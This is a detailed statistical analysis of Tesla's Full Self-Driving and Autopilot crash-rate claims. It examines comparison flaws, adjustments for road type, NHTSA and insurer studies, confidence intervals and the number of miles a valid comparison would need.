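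The result for Tesla's oldest cars is harder to believe. At one major collision every 855,000 miles, they would crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle. Their owners may drive faster or in busier places. Or Tesla's count may be broader than Benedetti's, because it includes collisions that trigger other single-use restraints, such as explosive seat-belt tensioners, which may fire when the airbags do not. In that case the threefold figure would understate Tesla's lead. Tesla could resolve this by publishing a count of airbag deployments alone.

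### Why Benedetti does not conclude "three times safer"

Benedetti told Reuters that the corrected ratio does not mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because matching the crashes does not fix the method's other flaws.

One difference is that Teslas are newer, averaging 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility data that Reuters used. In the years between, almost every manufacturer added features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Koopman points out that any new car is therefore safer than the average one, so a buyer can't use the comparison to choose between a Tesla and another new car. He suggests General Motors' Super Cruise, another driver-assistance system, as a fairer comparison.

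Tesla's table gives some idea of how much the car itself can affect crash rates without FSD. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as those without. Not all of that difference is due to the features, because the two groups also have different owners and may use different roads. Car age can also bias the comparison against Tesla when crashes are counted by airbag deployment. Older cars tend to have fewer airbags, so some crashes that would count in a new Tesla might not count in an old saloon.

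The comparison also doesn't adjust for road type. People drive FSD mostly on highways, which are easier, so an airbag-to-airbag comparison over all roads still overstates the system's advantage. By Tesla's own figures, this difference in road use inflated the November ratio by about a quarter. The correction could be larger or smaller for the average American, because Tesla inferred that driver's highway crash rate from its own cars.

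A third problem with the comparison is that FSD has a human driver too. Ten of the researchers told Reuters that, for this reason, Tesla is not comparing its technology with human drivers at all. It is comparing an average person in an average car with a Tesla owner who has help from software, watches it and chooses when to use it.

These flaws also undermine Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. Some of the researchers called the figure meaningless. It assumes that Teslas on FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including freight lorries and motorcycles, and that each replacement is at least seven times safer.

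### Tesla's preferred comparison and Koopman's critique

Tesla concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower its estimate of the national average. It calls comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" test, because the cars belong to one fleet and send their data through the same system. Tesla says the comparison with the national average only reinforces that result.

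Tesla is right that the comparison within its fleet is better, because it avoids the mismatch between tows and airbags and most of the difference in vehicle age. But that comparison yields a factor of about 2.4, and Tesla advertises the much larger figure from the comparison it considers weaker.

Koopman makes the same substitution for highways in the November report. He compares FSD's 8.9 million miles between crashes with the 5 million for modern Teslas driven manually, instead of the national 1.5 million, which reduces the advantage from 5.9-fold to 1.8-fold. He doesn't trust the smaller figure either, because Tesla defines its highway category only loosely, by map data, lane count and controlled access, and high-speed roads vary widely in risk. In one set of Pennsylvania data he cites, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate per mile of the Pennsylvania Turnpike.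 If FSD drivers favour interstates while other drivers use more rural state routes, grouping these roads together as "highway" could hide a large difference in risk.

Another of Koopman's arguments is weaker. Tesla's baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, whereas NHTSA reports 1.92 times as many deaths per mile on rural roads as on urban ones. Koopman multiplies the two ratios to get a 5.7-fold discrepancy. But rural roads are not the same as highways, and one ratio counts airbag crashes while the other counts deaths. Both ratios can be correct, because a fast rural road can have few crashes and still have many deaths if its crashes are more severe.

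Koopman argues that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion about FSD's practical safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not find the system more dangerous than manual driving. That is a reasonable judgement of the sevenfold claim. The comparison within Tesla's fleet is better evidence, although it may not hold after adjusting for differences in roads and drivers.

### A check against NHTSA's crash reports

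No regulator has publicly vouched for Tesla's figures. When Reuters asked NHTSA about the safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever independently evaluated the claims. Outsiders can still roughly check the figures by combining crash reports filed under the Standing General Order with Tesla's mileage announcements.

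Motorhead counts 950 crashes in NHTSA's file from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla had Autopilot or FSD engaged and an airbag deployed. Of these, 536 were on highways and 414 on other roads.

Tesla owners had passed 8 billion cumulative miles on FSD by February 18, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), and 12 billion by July 23, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, which cites Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy. Four billion miles in 155 days is about 26 million a day. At that rate, owners would have driven roughly 7 billion miles on FSD over the nine months.

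At Tesla's July rate of one major collision per 5.5 million miles, 7 billion FSD miles would produce about 1,270 major collisions. NHTSA's file has only 950 airbag crashes, or one per 7.4 million miles. The federal count should be higher, since it includes crashes on Autopilot, crashes in which the driver took over up to 30 seconds before impact, and crashes in which airbags deployed in another vehicle.

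The most likely explanation is that the reports cover only the United States, while the mileage is worldwide. If a quarter of the miles were driven abroad, Tesla's rate would imply about 950 crashes, the same as the federal count. Some of the gap could also come from Tesla's inclusion of other restraints or from crashes missing from NHTSA's file.

The check therefore gives no sign that Tesla's published rate omits large numbers of crashes that the company reports to the government. It cannot establish the true FSD rate, because an unknown share of the 950 crashes involved Autopilot. It also could not reveal crashes that Tesla doesn't report at all, because both the crash reports and the mileage come from Tesla.

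Tesla's FSD mileage is uncertain. Tesla reported 1.3 billion FSD miles for the third quarter of 2025, but the dashboard it prepared for European regulators shows nearly 2 billion for the whole year. At an average of 11 million miles a day, the second quarter would have added another billion, so the two figures cannot cover the same driving. The dashboard may include only some cars or software versions.

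Critics have misread the federal crash data too. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, called July 2026 the worst month on record because Tesla reported 236 crashes, up from 135 in March. But FSD mileage was also growing, so the rise may reflect only the additional driving.

Motorhead compares crashes with mileage and argues that the rate is getting worse. There were 2.7 times as many airbag crashes as in the same months of 2025. FSD mileage grew at least 2.1-fold, if people drove no more on FSD in early 2025 than they did that spring. Crashes per FSD mile may therefore have risen by as much as a quarter. Part of that rise would come from harder roads, because the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the November crash rates for each type of road, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

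Motorhead's title goes further and calls FSD "less safe than humans", which the airbag counts do not support. One airbag crash per 7.4 million miles is about 3.5 times better than the national rate implied by Benedetti's correction, or about 2.6 times better if a quarter of the miles were driven abroad. These ratios have the same problems as Tesla's own, because of newer cars, easier roads and supervising drivers.

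## Adjusting for road type, driver and car

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes some of the problems in the headline figure, but drivers still choose where and when to use the software. Regulators and researchers have tried to account for that choice since the early days of Autopilot. The best-known official attempt failed because most of the mileage records were incomplete.

### The 40% claim about Autosteer

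In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first investigation of Autopilot, opened after a Tesla drove under a lorry trailer in Florida, killing the driver. NHTSA (2017) found no defect and reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Tesla's cars after the company installed Autosteer. Musk publicised the figure the same day, but the agency did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind it.

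NHTSA sensibly counted all the driving of 43,781 cars before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so drivers could not distort the result by choosing when to switch the system on.

The research firm Quality Control Systems sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its reanalysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), roughly reproduced the agency's calculation. Its figures were 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it (0.81 per million miles), a ratio of 0.61.

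The crash counts were usable, but most of the mileage was not. Splitting a car's miles into those driven before and after installation requires its odometer reading at installation. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and for most cars these differed or were missing. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to either period but kept the crashes.

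| Odometer readings in the data | Cars | Crashes before Autosteer | Crashes after Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million miles | 64 in 52.8 million miles |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million miles | 45 in 63.2 million miles |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 miles | 46 in 78.4 million miles |
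| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 in 0 miles | 32 in 41.5 million miles |

The 14,260 cars in the third row added 15 crashes but no miles to the "before" rate. Leaving out miles inflates a crash rate, and NHTSA left out a far larger share of the miles driven before installation than of those driven after it.

The data in the second row don't establish whether the crash rate rose or fell after Autosteer was installed. The gap between the two readings came to about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage that NHTSA counted before installation. The crash rate of these cars rose by about 60% if all of those miles came before Autosteer, but fell by about 77% if they all came after.

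The 59% rise in the crash rate in the first row, which critics of Tesla prefer and where the mileage is complete, is also weak evidence. It covers 13% of the cars, with so few crashes that the true change could be anything from a 4% to a 140% rise. The data also omit cars that were scrapped before they could receive Autosteer, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, a surprisingly high share unless written-off cars had dropped out of the data. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not vouch for the data either. In its statistical model, cars that had driven farther were less likely to have crashed, which makes little sense.

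Even with complete mileage data, the comparison would have had a problem, because Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking and other features during the "before" period. A comparison with the same models that never had Autopilot could have separated the effect of Autosteer from that of these changes, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla for data on those cars. By May 2018, the agency was calling its own calculation "cursory". When the reanalysis appeared, NHTSA told Insurance Journal (2019) that it was reviewing the report "with interest".

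### Goodall's correction for roads and age

Tesla made a similar claim in its quarterly reports, using different data. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the reports showed 43% fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot than in Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of that gap was due to road type. Tesla had not published mileage by road type, so he used other sources to fill in the missing data.

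1. **Where each group drives.** A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study had followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the manual miles.
2. **How much riskier the other roads are.** SHRP 2, an American study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars, found 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, counting those at least serious enough to report to the police. The second rate is 2.01 times the first.
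3. **What the roads alone would do.** If the freeway rate is 1, the Autopilot mix of roads gives 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07. The manual mix gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71. A system with no effect on safety would therefore show a ratio of 1.07 ÷ 1.71, or 0.63.
4. **What remains.** Tesla's figures gave a ratio of 0.57. Dividing that by 0.63 leaves about 0.9, so the 43% advantage shrinks to about 10%.

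Goodall also looked at age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners that suggested they were concentrated in age groups that crash less than average. If they had the same age mix as all American drivers, Tesla's crash rates would be 11% higher. This correction matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but much less when comparing Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas, because Tesla owners do both.

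The 10% result depends heavily on the second step. Goodall judged a broader class of SHRP 2 crashes to be the closest match to Tesla's airbag-and-restraint count. If he had used only airbag crashes, which were slightly more common per mile on freeways, Autopilot's advantage would have grown to about 47%. But SHRP 2 contains only about nine such crashes, too few to rely on. By contrast, in Tesla's own data for 2025, hand-driven cars had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Using that ratio in the same calculation would make Autopilot about a third worse than manual driving.

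Neither alternative is better than Goodall's estimate, because the sources divide roads differently and the cars have changed. Together they show that the result depended mostly on the assumption about roads. Only 7% of Autopilot's miles were on the slower roads where most manual driving took place, so there was little Autopilot and manual driving on similar roads to compare.

Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have since calculated better road-specific rates for human drivers, separating freeways from surface streets in several urban areas, using police reports from four states. Anyone applying these rates to Tesla would still have to match police-reported crashes to airbag deployments.

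### Tesla's rewritten history

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures. It said the old figures had included events in which no restraint deployed, crashes counted twice, and invalid mileage records. It also combined manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old figures with the new.

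The Autopilot rates fell by only 3.6% on average, but the manual rates are harder to explain. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The merged figure was 101.6. For that to be an average weighted by miles, about 99% of manual miles would have to have been driven without active safety features. In eight of the eleven quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the original rates, which is impossible for an average of the two.

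But automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive in a Tesla that has it, and a study of several makes found that owners left such systems on in 93% of cars. Similarly, Tesla's later data in the dashboard for European regulators show that cars without active safety features accounted for less than 1% of manual miles in North America in 2025.

The revision made Autopilot look much better. In that same quarter, its ratio to manual driving with active safety features had been 0.49, while its ratio to the merged group was 0.21. Goodall thinks Tesla may have classified the features in some unusual way or left out part of the driving with those features on. He has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, but anyone can check this arithmetic against archived copies of the company's reports.

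### FSD and manual driving on the same kinds of road

Tesla's dashboard allows a much better adjustment because it gives miles and collisions on four classes of road for both FSD and manual driving. The collision data cover North America from January to October 2025. According to Tesla, RDW took part in a months-long audit that checked which mode was in use in each collision and whether any collisions had been counted twice.

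On all roads combined, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.507 per million. Before any adjustment, the FSD rate is 0.39 times the hand-driven rate.

To adjust for road type, we calculate how many collisions the FSD miles would have produced at the manual rate for each class of road, a method statisticians call standardisation. On highways, the manual rate is 0.213 collisions per million miles. At that rate, FSD's 1,206 million highway miles would have produced 257 collisions, compared with the 142 that FSD had.

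| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | Manual collisions per million miles | Expected at manual rates | FSD collisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 0.213 | 257 | 142 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 201 | 0.459 | 92 | 29 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 423 | 0.760 | 321 | 162 | 0.50 |
| Local access (residential and service roads) | 82 | 0.999 | 82 | 49 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1,912 | | 753 | 382 | 0.51 |

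(The expected figures add up to 753 before rounding.)

The adjusted ratio is 0.51, so FSD's apparent reduction in major collisions falls from 61% to 49%. At the overall manual rate of 0.507, we would expect 969 collisions in the same mileage. Adjusting for FSD's easier roads lowers that expected number by more than 200.

The result is nearly the same whichever group's mix of roads we use. If the hand-driven Teslas had crashed at FSD's rate on each class of road, they would have had about 6,550 major collisions instead of 12,668, a ratio of 0.52. The pattern is similar for minor collisions, with a crude ratio of 0.39 and an adjusted ratio of 0.47.

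The factor of 2.4 between FSD and hand-driven Teslas in Tesla's February 2026 report is also this kind of crude comparison, and the same correction would reduce it to about 1.9. Basenor reported that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy made a similar claim in July 2026, that FSD goes twice as far between collisions as manual driving. Elluswamy did not publish the calculation.

Adjusting for road type can also favor Tesla. FSD's unadjusted rate of major collisions fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, while drivers were using it more on harder roads. If each class of road had kept its 2024 rate, the miles driven in 2025 would have produced 539 major collisions. The actual number was 382, which is 29% lower.

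### What the road classes leave out

The ratio depends on how finely roads are classified. It is 0.39 with all roads together, 0.48 with highways separated from other roads, and 0.51 with all four road classes. A finer division might raise it again, though the second increase was much smaller than the first. Other differences are unrelated to road type.

| Remaining difference | Which way it probably pushes | What would remove it |
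|---|---|---|
| Weather and visibility | Flatters FSD, if drivers switch it off in heavy rain or snow | Random assignment, or counting all miles of cars with and without FSD |
| Hard situations, such as roadworks and awkward junctions | Flatters FSD, if drivers take over where it does badly | The same |
| Time of day | Unclear: commuters may use FSD by day, and tired drivers at night | Random assignment, or matching miles by hour |
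| Traffic | Unclear: queues may cause more bumps but fewer airbag crashes | Random assignment, or matching miles by congestion |
| Who is driving | Probably flatters FSD | The same driver in both modes, or random assignment |
| Age and equipment of the car | Probably flatters FSD | The same car in both modes, or random assignment |

Tesla's quarterly figures hint that weather affects when drivers use FSD. On highways, hand-driven Teslas had 0.24 major collisions per million miles in the first three months of 2025 and 0.19 over the next six, while the rate with FSD rose from 0.09 to 0.12. Drivers turning FSD off on winter roads would produce this pattern, and Tesla's manual warns them that rain, snow and fog can "significantly degrade performance". But the difference could be chance, since FSD had only 25 highway collisions that winter, or FSD may cope better with winter than people do. Both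 rates also rose in October, which winter weather can't explain.

Tesla could easily compare more similar cars. Its FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, the newer generation of its onboard computer and cameras. Its manual group contains every car with active safety features, which may include many older ones with weaker automatic braking. In a separate study of lane changes, Tesla limited the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. It could publish collision rates by road class with the same limit.

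Comparing the same cars and owners would not ensure that FSD and human drivers faced equally difficult situations, as the lane-change study shows. On highways, Tesla counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones. FSD probably doesn't make changing lanes a hundred times safer, as those rates would imply, because the manual lane changes tend to be harder. A driver who has to force a way into a tight gap before an exit will often do it by hand, while FSD can wait for an easier opening or leave the manoeuvre to the driver.

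Drivers differ as well. People who pay for FSD may be older or more cautious than other Tesla owners, or they may drive long distances. Tesla also temporarily locks drivers out of FSD if they keep ignoring warnings to pay attention. Their driving then counts as manual, which removes some of the least attentive drivers from the FSD group.

The figures for manual driving also include drunk and distracted drivers. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) raises this problem for national crash rates. A system that only matches the average crashes more often than a sober, attentive driver would, so a careful driver can't conclude from a ratio of 0.51 that FSD would halve their own risk. This isn't a reason to remove drunk drivers from the baseline if FSD would replace some of their driving.

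Avoiding bad conditions probably could not explain FSD's whole advantage by itself. If FSD had no effect and drivers never used it in the most dangerous tenth of conditions, those miles would have to be nearly eleven times as dangerous as the rest to produce a ratio of 0.51. But several modest biases could together explain most of the advantage, because their effects multiply. Four biases, each making manual driving look 15% more dangerous relative to FSD, would turn a true ratio of 0.89 into 0.51. Tesla's data therefore make it likely that supervised FSD on this hardware has fewer major collisions than manual driving in comparable conditions, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

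### Comparisons that would narrow the uncertainty

Random assignment would account for every difference listed in the table. Tesla could choose half of a large group of eligible owners by lottery, give them FSD for several months, and count every collision in both halves, whichever mode the car was in. On average, the lottery would balance weather, roads, drivers and cars between the two halves, along with differences nobody had thought to measure.

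The effect in such a trial would be smaller than the effect on FSD miles alone. If the winners used FSD for 30% of their driving and it halved their crash rate there, their total crashes would fall by 15%. This is the overall effect of giving owners access to FSD, but detecting a smaller effect takes many more miles.

Comparing trips by the same driver on the same route is easier, because Tesla already has the records. If someone commutes along one road every day, sometimes on FSD and sometimes driving by hand, the person, car and road stay constant. But the driver may choose the mode based on conditions that also affect crash risk, such as snow, so Tesla would need to match the trips by weather and hour too.

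A third option is to compare cars with and without access to FSD over all the miles they drive. NHTSA tried something similar in 2017, though it compared the same cars before and after they received Autosteer. The design can work well if the odometer readings are accurate and there is a group of similar cars that did not receive the software, but people who buy the system may still differ from people who don't.

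### Evidence from insurers

Studies of insurance claims come closest to that last design, and the claims data don't come from the carmaker. The main American studies are from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

According to Quality Control Systems Corp.'s summary of an early HLDI study of the Tesla Model S, enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer claims for collision damage to the insured car. HLDI found no statistically significant change in claims for damage to other people's property or for injuries. These results are mildly favourable to Autopilot. But if the system prevented many crashes with other cars, claims for damage to those cars should also have fallen, unless there were too few such claims to detect a drop.

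An early HLDI bulletin concluded that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, was preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses. But by July 2024, IIHS (2024) saw little evidence that any Level 2 system prevented collisions, and its president, David Harkey, compared them to power windows and heated seats.

The change came from separating the effect of steering assistance from that of the equipment sold with it. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMW and Mini cars with the same two features had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no statistically significant further reduction. A simple comparison of cars with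 and without Level 2 systems would have made those systems appear responsible for reductions that came from features such as automatic emergency braking.

Automotive Dive explains that HLDI could not tell from its claims data what kind of road a crash had happened on. Low-speed crashes on residential streets, where drivers would rarely have used these systems, could therefore hide a benefit on highways. Tesla's dashboard does not have this weakness.

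*Convenience or safety system* (IIHS, 2024) used police reports to compare rates of rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on limited-access roads, where partial automation is meant to work. BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had crash rates no lower than those of BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower rates than Rogues with only the simpler features, which seemed to show that the system helped.

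The researchers then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch ProPILOT Assist on. Rogues with the system also crashed less on these roads. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explained at least part of the difference.

Tesla could run the same check by comparing how often FSD users and non-users crash when driving manually, in the same model and on the same class of road. If FSD users also crash less when driving manually, the drivers rather than the software account for part of the 0.51.

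These studies are better evidence about Autopilot than about FSD. The BMWs dated from 2013 to 2017 and the Nissans from 2017 to 2019, and their systems mostly kept a car in its lane. FSD also handles junctions and town streets, where manually driven Teslas have most of their major collisions, so it has more opportunities both to prevent crashes and to cause them.

Insurers could add to this evidence by recording claims and mileage separately for FSD and manual driving. A lower price for FSD miles would be weaker evidence than the claims themselves, because insurers also cut prices to win customers. An insurer can also profit from a discount even if FSD doesn't make driving safer, as long as drivers use it on easy miles that lead to few claims.

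## How many miles a comparison needs

The number of crashes a fleet has in a year depends partly on luck. The luck mostly averages out over thousands of crashes, as with hand-driven Teslas in North America. But when a fleet has only a dozen, luck can make its driving system look significantly better or worse than it is.

### Chance in a crash count

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process, in which every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, regardless of what happened on earlier miles. The typical chance variation in a count is the square root of the expected number. A fleet expected to have 100 crashes in a year will usually have between 80 and 120, while one expected to have four could easily have two or seven.

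A 95% confidence interval is the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If the model is correct, intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time.

| Crashes counted | 95% interval for the long-run average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |
| 382 (FSD's major collisions in the North American dashboard) | 345 to 422 |

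The relative precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not directly on the miles driven. Halving the relative width of its confidence interval takes about four times as many crashes. A safer system therefore needs more miles to reach the same relative precision, because it crashes less often.

When a system has driven n miles without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its crash rate. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. We can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a million miles without a crash are still compatible with a rate of three crashes per million miles.

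Crashes are not fully independent, because one snowstorm can cause many on the same day. Tesla checked for this in its North American data and found that the variance in daily major highway collisions for hand-driven Teslas was 3.7 times what the Poisson model predicts, which makes the proper interval almost twice as wide. Tesla sensibly used a model that allows for clustering in that comparison. FSD's daily counts showed almost no excess variation, but with only one major highway collision every two days, moderate clustering would be hard to detect.

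### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

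A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and the comparison then needs far more miles. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as safe as human drivers. A test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Tesla's customers drive far more, about 42 million miles a day on FSD. Their total took 24 days to go from 13 billion to 14 billion miles, which it passed on August 27, 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026).

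| What the miles would show about deaths | Miles | 100 test cars | Tesla's customers at the August 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadlier than people, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1 week |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 7 months |
| A 20% improvement on people | 11 billion | 500 years | 9 months |
| A 5% improvement on people | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years | 14 years |

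Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. Tesla instead collected the miles by selling the system first and having its customers supervise it. It now has enough miles to measure even a death rate fairly precisely, if the deaths are counted correctly.

But Kalra and Paddock studied cars that drive themselves, as did a researcher named Smith in an earlier calculation. According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), Smith estimated that an automated car would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and without human assistance, to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Miles driven on FSD (Supervised) don't count toward that total because a human has to supervise the car. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 10 million autonomous miles by December. Even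 if nobody had died in them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their death rate at 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

Other evidence can reduce the number of miles needed, but this requires an assumption. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) combines road tests with what engineers believed beforehand. If they were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than people, 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million. Such confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, but someone who does not share that confidence has no reason to accept the shorter test. The method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's when the claim to be proved is close to the level of safety the engineers were aiming for.

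### The European customer data

Tesla's figures from Europe show how much a small collision count can vary. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that customers in five countries had 12 collisions in 102.1 million km on FSD from April 10 to August 24, 2026. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 collisions in 1,295.7 million km. Alvarez does not say whether these counts include minor collisions.

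The rates are 0.118 and 0.484 collisions per million km, a 4.1-fold gap. To find its 95% interval, we first need the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/12 + 1/627) ≈ 0.29

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.77. Dividing and multiplying 4.1 by that factor gives an interval of about 2.3 to 7.3. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the data do not distinguish a system that halves collisions from one that cuts them by 85%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 12 FSD collisions, so more data on manual driving would barely narrow the interval.

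The 4.1 also mixes different kinds of road. Highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance.

| Road | FSD | Manual | FSD collisions expected at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 15.5 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 25.0 |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 40.5 |

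Dividing 40.5 by 12 gives an adjusted ratio of 3.4, with an interval of about 1.9 to 6.0. Twelve collisions therefore provide better evidence for FSD than a sceptic might expect, although the drivers, cars and conditions may still differ.

Tesla had published two earlier counts. *Netherlands* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the results of the first, which covered only that country. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports the second.

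| Count up to | FSD collisions | FSD distance | Tesla's ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 3 | 23.6 million km | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11 |
| July 26 | 6 | 65.7 million km | 5.2 | 2.4 to 12 |
| August 24 | 12 | 102.1 million km | 4.1 | 2.3 to 7.3 |

The intervals overlap so much that the true ratio may not have changed, although someone who saw only the headlines might think that FSD improved sharply in early summer and then got worse. Six of the 12 collisions happened in the last four weeks, which accounted for 36% of the distance. If the risk per kilometre had stayed constant, six or more would fall in those weeks nearly a quarter of the time.

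The July count had no highway collisions in 41.9 million km, yet Tesla claimed an 8.5-fold advantage on highways. Dividing by a rate of zero gives no finite ratio. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 highway collisions over that distance, so Tesla seems to have divided by one collision instead of none. The same substitution reproduces the 3.4-fold highway advantage Tesla claimed in June, when the count also had no highway collisions.

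A more defensible figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit for zero collisions in 41.9 million km at 3 / 41.9, or 0.072 per million km. The manual rate was 0.205, so Tesla could have said with 95% confidence that it was at least 2.9 times FSD's highway collision rate, setting aside differences in drivers and conditions. Over the next four weeks, FSD had three highway collisions in 23.6 million km.

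Zero collisions in a smaller sample is much weaker evidence. Tesla also told regulators that its European test fleet had driven 793,000 miles on FSD without a collision caused by the system. At their usual rate, customer cars driven by hand would average only 0.6 collisions over that distance, and would have none more than half the time. Tesla also left collisions that it did not blame on FSD out of the European count, whereas its customer counts include crashes regardless of fault.

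In June, RDW wrote in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that Dutch cars had covered about 24 million km on the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla counted three collisions over almost the same distance up to June 5. Both can be true if RDW did not consider those three relevant. RDW's statement would then be a judgement about the incidents, not a count of zero collisions, so the rule of three would not apply.

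The collision counts have had little outside checking. Alvarez writes that Reuters independently verified them, but the investor site Webull says only that Reuters reported them. RDW does require monthly reports from Tesla and can investigate further.

European mileage has since passed 160 million km, according to an October report by Tencent News on Tesla's third-quarter results, which gave no new collision count. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating FSD's European collision rate to within 20% would take about 96 collisions, or roughly 820 million km at the rate so far.

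### Expected and known deaths

FSD has now covered enough miles for a rough calculation of expected deaths. The American traffic death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, there would be 154 deaths in 14 billion miles.

Newer estimates change the answer only slightly. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) put the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which gives 139 deaths. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, estimated 1.12 for the first half of the year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), which gives 157.

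The website Tesla Death listed six deaths under FSD by late October. Dividing 154 by six suggests that FSD is about 26 times less deadly than ordinary driving. Chance cannot explain this gap, since the 95% interval for a count of six is only about 2 to 13. But both the 154 and the six are unreliable for other reasons.

The count of six FSD deaths is probably too low, because some of the 104 deaths that the site lists under Autopilot may have involved FSD. If all 104 did, the total would be 110. That is surely too high for the deaths on the list, because many of the Autopilot crashes happened before FSD was in wide use. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say where the correct count falls between 6 and 110.

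The figure of 154 is probably too high for a fair comparison. Cars using FSD are newer than the national average and drive on easier roads. The national rate also includes motorcycles, whose death rate per mile Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. Some of FSD's miles were also driven outside the United States, where death rates differ.

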